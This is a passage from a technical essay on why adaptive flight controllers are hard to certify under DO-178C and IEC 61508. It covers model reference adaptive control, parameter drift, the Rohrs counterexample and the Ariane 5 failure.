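| Gain scheduling | A table of gains for different flight conditions | Which entry the program uses | No |
| Frozen model | A function learned from data | Only the measurements and commands | No |
| In-service adaptation | The adaptation law and the starting gains | The gains themselves | Yes |

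Gain scheduling causes the most confusion. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls it the most widely used adaptive flight control technology but considers it only partly adaptive. A scheduled controller never checks whether the aircraft responds well to the gains it looks up in its table. If part of a wing breaks off, the program keeps using the entry for an intact aircraft at that airspeed. Jacklin points out that a table covering every degree of damage would need infinitely many entries.

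A frozen model may use the same learning algorithms as an adaptive controller, but it stops learning before it enters service. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that Goodrich and Barron Associates developed to work out an aircraft's fuel level from its tank sensors. The engineers trained it on data from a detailed simulation of the fuel system, checked it against separate data and then fixed its weights, the multipliers inside the network. It replaced a large lookup table and, like the table, always gives the same reading for the same sensor signals.

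An adaptive controller can adapt continuously in service or only from time to time. Some designs calculate new gains continuously but apply them only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure.

### A controller that learns two gains

Model reference adaptive control is the simplest method to analyze in full. Engineers specify how the aircraft should respond, and the adaptation law adjusts the gains until the real response matches. In the example below, *y* is the aircraft's pitch rate in degrees per second, *u* is the elevator deflection in degrees (positive for nose-up) and *r* is the pitch rate the pilot asks for. A dot over a letter means the rate of change of that quantity.

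Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Here it obeys

ẏ = −*a* *y* + *b* *u*,

where *a* describes how quickly a pitching motion dies away by itself and *b* describes how strongly the elevator acts. The engineers know neither number, only that *b* is positive. The reference model is the response they want:

ẏₘ = −*a*ₘ *y*ₘ + *b*ₘ *r*, with *a*ₘ > 0.

The controller multiplies the measurement and the pilot's command by two adjustable gains:

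*u* = *k*_y *y* + *k*_r *r*.

If the engineers knew the plant, they could calculate the gains that make it behave exactly like the model. These ideal gains are *k*_y\* = (*a* − *a*ₘ)/*b* and *k*_r\* = *b*ₘ/*b*. For a plant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and a model with *a*ₘ = *b*ₘ = 3, they are −1.0 and 1.5. Since the engineers don't know the plant, the program measures the tracking error, *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ, and changes the gains by the adaptation law

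k̇_y = −γ *e* *y* and k̇_r = −γ *e* *r*.

The constant γ, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning. Suppose γ is 2 and the aircraft is pitching up at 2 degrees per second, 0.5 more than the model's rate. The law then lowers *k*_y by 2 per second, or 0.04 in a 20-millisecond cycle. A gain of −0.50 becomes −0.54, so the elevator opposes the motion slightly more.

To show that this process settles, start with the equation for the error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

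ė = −*a*ₘ *e* + *b*[(*k*_y − *k*_y\*) *y* + (*k*_r − *k*_r\*) *r*].

The first term makes the error decay, and the rest is the effect of having the wrong gains. Next, combine the tracking error and the gain errors into one quantity that cannot be negative:

*V* = ½*e*² + (*b*/2γ)[(*k*_y − *k*_y\*)² + (*k*_r − *k*_r\*)²].

This is a Lyapunov function, which plays a role like that of energy in mechanics. If it can never increase, the system cannot run away. Differentiating *V* and substituting the equations for ė, k̇_y and k̇_r produces two groups of terms containing the gain errors. They are equal and opposite, because the adaptation law was chosen to make them so, and what remains is

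V̇ = −*a*ₘ *e*².

So *V* never rises, and neither the tracking error nor the gains can grow without limit. Since *V* cannot fall below zero, the total of *e*² over all future time is at most *V*(0)/*a*ₘ, where *V*(0) is the starting value. Every signal is bounded, so the error cannot change arbitrarily fast. If it kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, the total of *e*² would therefore eventually exceed this bound. The tracking error must shrink to zero, although it may grow for a while first.

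The proof does not show that the gains reach their ideal values. If the pilot holds a steady command, gains of −2.5 and 3.0 produce the same final pitch rate as −1.0 and 1.5, so the error disappears and the gains stop changing at whichever pair they have reached. The controller can identify the right pair only if the commands vary enough for different pairs to produce different responses, a condition called persistent excitation.

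The proof also does not establish when the error will become small, but it does limit the error's size. If the aircraft starts on the model's path and only *k*_y is wrong, by 2, the error can never exceed 2√(2/γ). That is 2 degrees per second for γ = 2 and 0.2 for γ = 200, which suggests that faster learning is always better. Engineers can calculate this bound only if they know *b* and how wrong the gain is. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) makes the general point that Lyapunov theory cannot give the maximum learning error without the real, detailed dynamics of the system.

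The result depends on all of these assumptions:

- The plant has exactly the form given, with no further lag, delay or flexing structure between the elevator and the sensor.
- *a* and *b* stay constant while the controller learns. A sudden change restarts the argument with a new *V*(0), and continual change breaks it.
- The engineers know the sign of *b*. If damage reversed the elevator's effect, the law would push the gains the wrong way.
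- Some pair of gains makes the plant match the model.
- The sensor is exact, and no gust or other disturbance acts on the aircraft.
- The elevator moves as far and as fast as the program commands.
- The pilot's command is bounded, and the program updates the gains continuously.

### What other methods change

The controller above is direct, because the law adjusts the gains themselves. An indirect controller estimates properties of the aircraft, such as *a* and *b*, and calculates its gains from the estimates. Many designs also keep a conventional controller with fixed gains and add a learned correction to its output, an arrangement called adaptive augmentation.

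In neural-network augmentation, the correction is a weighted sum of many functions of the measurements, and the weights change in flight. This lets the controller compensate for effects more complicated than a wrong value of *a* or *b*, but it makes the learned state harder to interpret. Jacklin considers a single neuron with six weighted inputs and one output. Finding its six weights takes at least six linearly independent sets of inputs. The sets may not be independent if one input is the square of another, or if two accelerometers on the same wing measure nearly the same motion. Different weights may then fit all the data so far but give different outputs for later inputs. In larger networks, the learning may also stop at weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

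L1 adaptive control updates its estimates of the unknown effects very quickly, but filters out the fastest variations in the resulting correction before it reaches the actuator. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that in many other designs, a high adaptation gain causes rough transients and weakens stability, while a low one slows learning. The filter in L1 control lets designers speed up estimation as far as the computer allows without losing robustness. The stability guarantee still applies only to the range of aircraft behaviour assumed in the design.

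A controller based on online reinforcement learning has no reference model that specifies the desired response. It receives a numerical reward and changes its policy, the rule that selects actions, to collect more reward over time. To discover which actions work, it must sometimes try actions not yet known to be good, and the consequences may appear only several steps later. Model reference control is a type of supervised learning, in which the desired response is available for comparison. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that supervised learning poses the fewest verification problems of the main types of learning.

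### Two identical controllers with different histories

Suppose an operator installs the same controller in two aircraft. The numbers are invented, but they follow the equations above. Both copies have the same code, adaptation law and reference model (*a*ₘ = *b*ₘ = 3), and both start with *k*_y = −0.5 and *k*_r = 1.5. The elevator is equally effective on both aircraft (*b* = 2), but they are loaded differently. Aircraft A is naturally stable (*a* = 1). Aircraft B carries its load so far aft that a pitching motion grows by itself (*a* = −2). Each flies for an hour with enough varied commands for its controller to learn its ideal gains. Then each sensor reads 2 degrees per second while the pilot asks for zero.

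| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gain *k*_y | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gain after an hour | (1 − 3)/2 = −1.0 | (−2 − 3)/2 = −2.5 |
| Measurement | 2 | 2 |
| Elevator command | −1.0 × 2 = −2 | −2.5 × 2 = −5 |

Both controllers are deterministic. If engineers reset B's controller to its starting gains and replayed the exact sequence of measurements and commands from A, it would also learn −1.0 and command −2. But an engineer who knows only the code, the starting gains and the present measurement cannot tell whether the elevator will move by 2 degrees or by 5. As Wilkinson and colleagues put it, the performance of an adaptive system can be predicted only if its learning history is known. An engineer who also knew the current gains could predict the next command, but predicting the gains an hour ahead would require knowing everything the aircraft will meet in that hour.

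Fixed programs have memory too, but the pitch limiter's average, for example, soon loses each old reading. The adaptive gain is a running total,

*k*_y(*t*) = *k*_y(0) − γ∫*e* *y* dτ,

so nothing drops out. A gust in the first minute can still affect the response an hour later, unless later learning happens to cancel it.

The difference matters for safety because a gain that suits one aircraft may not suit the other. With A's gain of −1.0, aircraft B would obey ẏ = 2*y* − 2*y* = 0, so a disturbance would stay the same size until the controller learned a stronger gain.

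### The dispute over non-determinism

In 2006, Jacklin headed a slide "Most Controllers Are Deterministic" and attributed non-determinism to the environment they learn from. He thought it reasonable to require that an adaptive algorithm behave predictably when it starts from the same initial conditions and receives a specified history of inputs. He considered it only partly reasonable to hold the controller responsible for an unpredictable environment, since engineers build it to cope with unforeseen damage and operating conditions. Critics still often object that adaptive controllers are non-deterministic. Rushby lists among the certification difficulties that an adaptive controller is "not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm", and Jacklin's own 2008 paper ascribes high degrees of non-determinism to adaptive flight control systems.

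In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) argues that engineers can in theory make an adaptive controller deterministic, for example by avoiding neural networks and starting from predetermined weights instead of random ones, but that in practice turbulence, noise and automated fault diagnosis can bring non-determinism back. Turbulence and noise also affect a fixed controller, but nobody calls it non-deterministic because of them, since its response to today's gust does not depend on last week's gusts.

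Wilkinson and colleagues stop using the word "nondeterministic". They point out that every physical system contains some randomness, and that even a conventional program can give different outputs for the same inputs if its parts run in parallel and share memory. They think assurance depends on whether engineers understand the effect of the adaptation well enough to predict and verify it.

The two-history example supports them. Random starting weights and uncontrolled parallel execution do cause non-determinism, but engineers can remove both and still be unable to say which gain a controller will hold after an hour. Rushby's phrase also contains a second objection, that the algorithm is fixed, which is harder to answer. The algorithm is fixed if it includes the adaptation law, because the gains are then just data. But if "the algorithm" means the rule that turns a measurement into an elevator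 command, it changed from −0.5 × *y* to −2.5 × *y* during aircraft B's flight.

Jacklin is also concerned that even a deterministic controller may have to restart in flight. If aircraft B's computer restarts with the original gain of −0.5, the aircraft obeys ẏ = 2*y* − *y* = *y*, and any pitching motion doubles about every 0.7 seconds until the controller has learned enough to stop it. The computer could save its learned gains and resume from −2.5, but if bad gains had led to the restart, it would resume with those.

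### Learning from noise

The proof assumed an exact sensor. A real one adds noise, which has the worst effect when the controller is working well. Suppose an indirect controller estimates the elevator's effectiveness by dividing each change in response by the change in elevator that caused it. If the true ratio is 2 and the measurement error is up to 0.1 (invented figures again), a one-degree elevator movement produces a measured response between 1.9 and 2.1, so the estimate is good. Once the aircraft is flying steadily, the elevator may move by only 0.05 degrees. The measured response is then between 0 and 0.2, and the estimate between 0 and 4. The controller divides by this estimate to get its gains, so an estimate near zero would make them extremely large. Jacklin writes in both his slides and his paper that near the best control setting, the learning algorithm begins to fit its parameters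 to the noise.

Noise can also push a gain steadily in one direction. Suppose the controller from the derivation is holding the aircraft level, with *r* and *y*ₘ both at zero. The tracking error then equals the measurement, and the adaptation law becomes

k̇_y = −γ *y*².

A square is never negative, so *k*_y can only fall. If γ = 2, noise with a root-mean-square value of 0.1 degrees per second, too fast for the aircraft to follow, lowers the gain by 0.02 per second, or 72 in an hour. This is called parameter drift. Nguyen illustrates it with a bounded disturbance under which the control signal stays bounded but the adaptive parameter grows without limit. A pilot might not notice the drift until late in the process.

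In the simplified plant, a gain of −72 would just make the aircraft respond faster. Real aircraft have actuators that take time to move and structures that bend, and both limit how strong the feedback can be.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs all relied on the unrealistic assumption that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the actuator and the output. With that knowledge, designers could ensure that the part of the loop the proof depends on never delayed a sinusoidal signal by more than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle. Within that limit,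 the product of error and measurement has the right sign on average, so the adaptation law moves the gains in the right direction. Every physical system has extra lag at high frequencies, which removes that guarantee.

Their example uses a plant whose transfer function, the ratio of output to input written in terms of the frequency variable *s*, is

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The first factor is the plant ẏ = −*y* + 2*u* from the derivation. The second is a fast, well-damped lag that leaves slow signals almost unchanged. The designer does not know about this lag and omits it. The reference model again has *a*ₘ = *b*ₘ = 3, so the designer expects the controller to learn gains of −1.0 and 1.5. Those values are also safe on the full plant. The standard stability test shows that a fixed *k*_y keeps the loop stable as long as it does not go below about −17, so the intended gain could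 be about 17 times larger before the loop lost stability.

Rohrs and colleagues then simulated the adaptive controller with the command *r* = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1*t*), a small constant plus a sinusoid of about two and a half cycles per second. At that frequency, the full plant delays its input by half a cycle, so the output moves down when the command moves up. No choice of gains within the stable range can correct this, but the adaptation law keeps changing them. The product of error and command is negative on average, so *k*_r rises, which makes the opposing output larger. The product of error and output is positive on average, so *k*_y falls. The constant part of the command does not stop this drift, because raising *k*_r by 1 and lowering *k*_y by 1 leaves the steady response unchanged. The gains moved in this direction until the loop became unstable.

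The paper's general argument concerns the structure of the adaptation law, which multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If the error contains *A* sin(ω*t* + φ) and the other signal contains *C* sin ω*t*, their product has a constant part, ½*AC* cos φ, and integrating it gives

½*AC* *t* cos φ,

which grows for as long as the signals continue. An input of limited size can therefore produce an output of unlimited size, and Rohrs and colleagues call such an element an infinite-gain operator. A disturbance in the measured output enters both signals, so it can cause growth at any frequency, even if it is constant.

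A pilot is unlikely to command a large oscillation at exactly the worst frequency, so the simulated command is somewhat contrived. The disturbance result is more troubling, because no designer can eliminate small persistent disturbances such as the 60-hertz hum from electrical wiring. The 1983 version of the paper concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a revision under the same title that limited this conclusion to the algorithms as the cited literature presented them. The revision did not settle how the adaptive systems already in use differed from those theoretical ones.

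It also discussed excitation as a possible remedy. With enough excitation, the idealized system returns to its target exponentially fast and can tolerate some modelling error. The tolerable error may be extremely small, however, and the excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. The sinusoid that destabilized the simulated plant would count as sufficient excitation by the usual measure.

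### The standard repairs

Engineers now rarely use the plain adaptation law. The usual repairs stop it, weaken it or confine it, and each has a cost.

| Repair | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops learning while the error is below a threshold | A small error may remain permanently |
| Added excitation | Adds a test signal so that the response stays larger than the noise | Steady control gets worse |
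| Leakage | Pulls each gain back towards a preset value | The controller gradually forgets what it has learned |
| Projection | Keeps each gain within preset limits | The right gain may lie outside them |

A leakage term of −0.05(*k*_y + 1) pulls the gain back towards −1.0. When the noise lowers *k*_y by 0.02 per second, this term stops the drift at −1.4, where the two effects balance. On aircraft B, which needs a gain of −2.5, the same term erases most of what the controller has learned within about a minute of quiet flight. The gain moves back towards −1.0, the value at which that aircraft stops damping out disturbances, and the controller has to learn again at the next disturbance.

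Projection is simpler to check because engineers can analyze the whole permitted range in advance. A lower limit of −10 would keep *k*_y well away from the −17 at which the loop in the counterexample fails. But engineers must choose the limits without knowing what will happen to the aircraft. With a limit of −2, aircraft B would still be stable, though slower than the model. With a limit of −0.8, its pitching motion would grow however long the controller learned. Nguyen treats less accurate command following as a fundamental trade-off of these bounding methods, and warns that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft's dynamics change substantially.

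Engineers also have to limit the speed of learning. Going by the bound from the proof, γ should be very large, but Jacklin reports that high adaptation gains often cause high-frequency oscillation in the tracking error, especially when measurements are noisy. He says engineers usually find a compromise by trial and error in detailed simulations.

Researchers have since used the plant of Rohrs and colleagues as a benchmark. Nguyen applies optimal control modification to it, a method that adds a damping term to the adaptation law. The limit on the size of that term depends on the kind of uncertainty in the plant. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* reports that a different algorithm, retrospective cost adaptive control, stabilizes the plant and follows a sinusoidal command even though the model omits the high-frequency dynamics. The counterexample therefore does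 not rule out adaptive control in general. But success on one published plant does not show how much unmodelled lag a controller will tolerate on another. Engineers still have to choose the dead-zone threshold, the leakage rate or the gain limits before the aircraft meets the conditions that will test them.

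## Which steps of certification fail for an adaptive controller, and which survive?

DO-178C divides the approval of an airborne program into dozens of separate objectives, so engineers can check one by one which are harder to meet with an adaptive controller. Wilkinson and colleagues did this in an appendix to their FAA study. For each objective they examined, they listed its purpose, any difficulty an adaptive controller adds, and the techniques that might overcome it.

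NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive methods in the first phase of the study, and Honeywell produced the appendix in the second. The Honeywell engineers found adaptive systems too varied to judge as a group, so they picked one example, a flight controller that uses supervised learning on board the aircraft. It calculates new parameter values during flight but applies them only when triggered. The engineers required its parameters to stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and its tracking error to settle close to zero. A controller that met both requirements would be easier to certify than many other adaptive designs.

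The team ran short of resources before finishing the analysis and could not decide whether some objectives pose special difficulties. The appendix covers development, verification and tool qualification, but omits the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Its entries are engineering judgements, since nobody took a real controller through the process, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend doing so. *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013) presents the same Honeywell research, so it is not independent evidence.

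### Too many learned states to test

An adaptive controller's learned state is the set of its current parameter values, which depend on its past operation. Testers have to cover the inputs for every learned state, whereas for a fixed program they vary only the inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many learned states, even when engineers limit each parameter's range.

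Testing at evenly spaced values makes the number of combinations finite, but it still grows very quickly. With 100 values for each parameter, *n* parameters have 100ⁿ combinations. The times below assume a million tests a second.

| Adjustable parameters | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |

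A real test takes much longer than a millionth of a second, because the simulated aircraft has to fly a manoeuvre. The tester must also repeat the whole set at different airspeeds, weights and altitudes. Jacklin describes the usual practice of simulating every combination of selected values, and concludes that it easily becomes intractable unless the values are so sparse that large regions go unexplored. He does not think that would be acceptable for certification. (His own illustration, three parameters with five values each, needs 125 runs. The paper prints 243, which is 3⁵ instead of 5³.)

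Random sampling avoids the explosion. If a tester draws a million learned states at random and the controller passes in all of them, the tester can be 99% confident that fewer than about five in a million states drawn the same way would fail, however many parameters there are. But controllers in service may not reach states with the same frequencies as the test sample. Nobody knows what those frequencies will be, and a process such as parameter drift can move many controllers into the same rarely sampled region.

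Engineers can also search directly for conditions that make the controller unstable. Jacklin describes RASCLE, a NASA Langley tool that tries to find them in as few simulation runs as possible by varying the simulated conditions in the direction in which stability falls fastest. A search that finds no instability is weaker evidence than one that does, because it may have stopped at a local minimum of stability and missed a lower one elsewhere.

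### No known right answer

A tester needs an expected result before running a test. For the pitch controller from the earlier example, the tester cannot work one out from the code and the input alone, because the copies on aircraft A and B produce different elevator commands from the same measurement. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the learned state, which they describe as unobservable and therefore unknown.

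That seems too pessimistic for a controller on a test bench, where engineers can read the gains from memory or set them. According to a note in the appendix, the example controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. If the tester sets *k*_y to −2.5 and supplies a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second with no pilot command, the expected output is −5 degrees of elevator. But this test confirms only that the program multiplies correctly, not that −2.5 is the right gain for the aircraft. The tester could instead check the outcome, for example whether the pitching motion dies away within two seconds. Someone must then write a requirement that is reasonable for every condition the aircraft might be in.

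Jacklin suggests testing the learning algorithm separately, on contrived aircraft models with a single known solution. The tester then knows which gains the algorithm should reach, and can add noise to see how far its results are from those gains. These tests show that the basic algorithm works under known conditions, but they cannot verify a controller with more parameters than the data can determine.

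Manufacturers also have to decide which learned state to present for approval. In slides published by the FAA (2021), industry representatives ask whether the agency could accommodate a product that falls short of the standard "out of the box" but quickly exceeds it after learning. They also ask in how many representative environments it would have to show the improvement.

### Complete coverage and a complete trace

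The adaptive part of the pitch controller needs only three lines of code, where `dt` is the length of one cycle:

`k_y := k_y - gamma * e * y * dt;`

`k_r := k_r - gamma * e * r * dt;`

`u := k_y * y + k_r * r;`

Because the code contains no decisions, a single test runs every statement, and MC/DC adds no further tests. The engineers can therefore record complete structural coverage after trying one pair of gains out of infinitely many. The arithmetic in a fixed control law has no branches either, but its engineers listed every set of gains beforehand and analyzed each one. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that structural coverage analysis cannot measure how completely the verification has covered the learned states. They suggest using formal proof to verify every path through the program, but add that even this would not be adequate for MC/DC.

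Tracing loses some of its value for a related reason. In the pitch limiter, tracing exposed a leftover maintenance branch because no requirement accounted for that code. In the adaptive controller, all three lines serve a requirement to reduce the tracking error. Suppose learning leaves *k*_y at −0.9 on aircraft B, which needs a gain below −1.0 to damp out disturbances. Any pitching motion will then double about every 3.5 seconds until the gain changes. A reviewer looking for untraced code will find none, because the danger comes from a gain that the program calculated after the review.

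Wilkinson and colleagues therefore list tracing among the harder objectives, both for showing that the program does everything intended and that it does nothing else. Jacklin marks the traceability document as no harder. These judgements are compatible because engineers can still link every line to a requirement, but the links no longer show that the program has no unintended behaviour.

### Properties of the whole loop

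Stability depends on the aircraft, sensors, control law and adaptation law together, but engineers have to divide the system requirements into pieces that programmers can code. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that reviewers can confirm, by reading the documents, that the divided requirements preserve stability and convergence.

For example, a programmer who averages a noisy pitch-rate signal adds a short delay. In the pitch limiter, the safety analysts could judge the delay by asking how close to a stall the aircraft might get in that time. The same delay in the adaptive controller violates the stability proof's assumption that there is no lag between the elevator and the sensor. A reviewer could not tell this from the averaging code.

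Worst-case processor time and memory use are harder to establish when the amount of computation depends on the learned state. The three lines above always take about the same time, but an indirect controller might repeat a calculation until its estimate of the aircraft settles, which could take 5 passes on one flight and 50 on another. If each pass takes half a millisecond (an invented figure), 50 passes take 25 milliseconds and overrun a 20-millisecond cycle. Engineers can limit the calculation to 30 passes, but the controller may then have to act on an estimate that has not settled. Some neural networks add neurons in flight, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that these networks may grow until the computer cannot process all the neurons in time.

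Jacklin also identifies a problem with redundancy. As he reads DO-178B, it prefers two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement indicates a fault. Two adaptive controllers may reach the same final state by different routes and not be comparable along the way. On aircraft A, a controller with gains of −1.0 and 1.5 and one with −2.5 and 3.0 settle at the same pitch rate. But when the aircraft has reached 1 degree per second on its way to a target of 2, the first commands 2 degrees of elevator and the second 3.5. A simple comparison of their outputs would signal a fault although both programs are working as designed.

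### The objectives that survive

Wilkinson and colleagues mark only one objective as definitely no harder: producing the executable code and integrating it into the target computer. They think conformance to the standards for requirements, design and coding might be no harder. They say "possibly" for partitioning, for the completeness of the integration output, and for explaining discrepancies in test results. Expected results are harder to determine for an adaptive controller, but once somebody has settled them, comparing them with the actual output is the same job as before.

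These objectives concern the program file or how the work was done, and neither changes in flight. A partition, for instance, keeps working regardless of the gains the program inside it has learned.

Jacklin made a similar comparison in 2008, using his own summary of DO-178B under 25 headings. He marked six as harder for adaptive systems: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, the plan for certification and the life-cycle data. He included the plan for certification partly because no established procedures existed for designing and testing such controllers. The life-cycle data are often incomplete because engineers usually tune the controller in simulation until something works, and rarely record what failed. Under DO-178B, engineers should define the tests before they write the code, which is difficult when they find the adaptation gains by trial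 and error.

| Step | Wilkinson and colleagues | Jacklin |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Preparing test cases and expected results | Harder | Harder |
| Tracing requirements to code | Harder | No harder |
| Qualifying software tools | Harder | No harder |
| Measuring structural coverage | Harder | Not listed separately |
| Bounding time and memory | Harder | Not listed separately |
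| Producing the executable code | No harder | No harder |
| Following coding standards | Possibly no harder | No harder |
| Partitioning | Possibly no harder | Not listed separately |
| Configuration management | Not assessed | No harder |
| Quality assurance | Not assessed | No harder |

Nineteen of Jacklin's 25 headings survive, but the evidence that the program will behave acceptably in service comes mainly from the headings that fail. The surviving headings mostly establish which program the engineers built and how carefully they worked.

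Even configuration management survives only in a narrow sense. Mechanics can confirm that the controllers on aircraft A and B have the same part number, although the two will move the elevator by different amounts. DO-178C requires engineers who store gains in a separate data file to show that its contents are correct and complete, but an adaptive controller in effect writes that file in flight, after the inspection.

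### Why service hours do not add up

If 100 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours with the same fixed program and no failure, the fleet has 100,000 failure-free hours. That supports a failure rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 99% confidence, by the earlier testing formula. The hours can be added together because every copy has the same failure rate in the same environment.

Copies of an adaptive controller that have learned different gains may fail at different rates. If aircraft *i* has a failure rate λᵢ, and each of *N* aircraft flies for *t* hours, the probability that none of them fails is

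e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)*t*) = e^(−*N*λ̄*t*),

where λ̄ is the average of the individual rates. A clean record therefore limits the average, and may reveal little about a particular aircraft. Suppose one controller in the fleet of 100 has learned gains that make it fail once in 1,000 hours, and the other 99 never fail. The average rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the fleet has a 37% chance of completing its 100,000 hours without a failure. Anyone who then applied the pooled figure to the bad aircraft would understate its failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

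A manufacturer could still use the average by treating each aircraft's learning history as part of its environment, and claiming that new aircraft will do as well on average if they learn in similar conditions. But the controllers keep learning, so even an aircraft's own record may not apply to its next hour. Many proposed controllers are also meant to cope with damage and control failures, which rarely occur in ordinary service. Engineers could record the gains and pool only the hours flown in equivalent learned states, but they would first have to know which states are equivalent.

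### How far other analyses agree

Some developers deny that there is a gap. Jacklin cites a 2005 presentation in which Santhanam argues that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin accepts that a company could write all the required documents for an adaptive controller, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA and the company's designated representative have to decide that, and when Jacklin wrote, they had no certified adaptive flight controller to use as a precedent.

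*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) provides support from outside Honeywell, although NASA Langley also sponsored this work. The researchers, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT, surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for civil aviation and grouped the certification gaps by type of algorithm instead of by DO-178C objective. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, they trace the basic conflict to the requirement for complete verification before operation.

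Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that standards such as DO-178B are effective in conservative fields because they incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and that they are likely to work less well where new designs appear faster than those lessons can accumulate. If he is right, better test and coverage methods would solve only part of the problem, because a new kind of controller could meet every written objective even if there were few earlier systems like it to learn from.

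### The industrial standard

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial safety standard, grades each technique at each of four safety integrity levels and discourages some techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI above level 1 and is neutral at level 1. The standard's entry is narrower, covering only the use of AI to correct faults. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system reassigns its functions to the remaining resources after a fault, has the same grades. A supplier may still use a technique graded "not recommended", but should justify it and obtain the assessor's agreement.

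Neither entry exactly describes a controller that adjusts its gains by a fixed law. An assessor might still be wary of such a controller at level 2 or above, because it also changes its response during operation.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current when ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report with an annex on how the standard applies to AI. The identical Australian edition, Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists its subjects as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A technical report provides information and cannot change the grades in the standard.

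### The missing techniques

Wilkinson and colleagues name two techniques that would make verification manageable, but they did not know of an existing version of either. One would divide the learned states into a few classes whose members behave alike, so that a few tests could represent each class. The other would measure how much of the learned state space the verification had covered, as structural coverage does for code.

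Testers already divide inputs into classes. For the pitch limiter, all angles above 12 degrees belong together because the program treats them alike. The simplified pitch controller shows why gains are more difficult. If *k*_y is held constant, a disturbance dies away when

−*a* + *b* *k*_y < 0, or *k*_y < *a*/*b*.

The boundary between the stable and unstable classes of gains is 0.5 for aircraft A and −1.0 for aircraft B, so a gain of −0.9 is stable on A but unstable on B. The classes therefore have to combine gains with aircraft conditions, and engineers often cannot list those conditions in advance.

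Mathematical analysis can sometimes cover infinitely many learned gains without testing any of them. Suppose engineers know that *a* is at least −2 and *b* is 2, and projection keeps *k*_y at or below −1.5. Then −*a* + *b* *k*_y is at most 2 − 3 = −1, so no permitted gain lets a disturbance grow in this model. This is why Wilkinson and colleagues want certification to rely more on analysis, simulation and formal proof. They say the difficulty of testing cannot be overcome unless analysis guides the tests.

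*Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) applied formal verification to a direct model reference controller of the same general kind. Tiwari wrote templates for the assumptions and guarantees with some terms left open. The algebra program QEPCAD then looked for values of those terms that would make the guarantee hold in every state the assumptions allow. Such a proof covers only aircraft that satisfy the assumptions, and damage may violate them. Jacklin doubts that officials will give much credit to a proof that only control specialists can follow.

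Model checking, another formal method, explores every state of a finite system. To use it on an adaptive controller, engineers have to round the continuous gains and measurements to a limited set of values. Jacklin notes that the search will probably miss important states if the rounding is too coarse.

Researchers have also proposed coverage measures for trained neural networks, such as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. These measures apply to one fixed set of weights, so they do not measure coverage of the states a network might learn later. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer discuss functions that engineers infer from data, such as perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They think more work is needed before machine learning can be used in safety-critical aircraft systems.

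Proofs, simulations and tests all depend on a statement of what the controller must achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the software problem is mainly one of developing correct and complete requirements, including limits on what the controller may learn.

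## Can requirements be written for situations nobody has foreseen?

Incomplete requirements caused disasters long before anyone proposed adaptive controllers for airliners. A fixed program can meet its specification exactly and still destroy the vehicle if the specification does not fit the situation.

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It relied on two identical inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement and ran almost the same software as the units on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to a function that aligns the units before launch. An Ariane 4 requirement kept this function running after lift-off, although Ariane 5 had no use for it then. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed became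 too large for the software to convert to an integer. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, because the project had planned only for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. Both units ran the same software, so both shut down. The supplier had followed its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. Nobody ran a ground test with simulated flight data, which would have exposed the fault.

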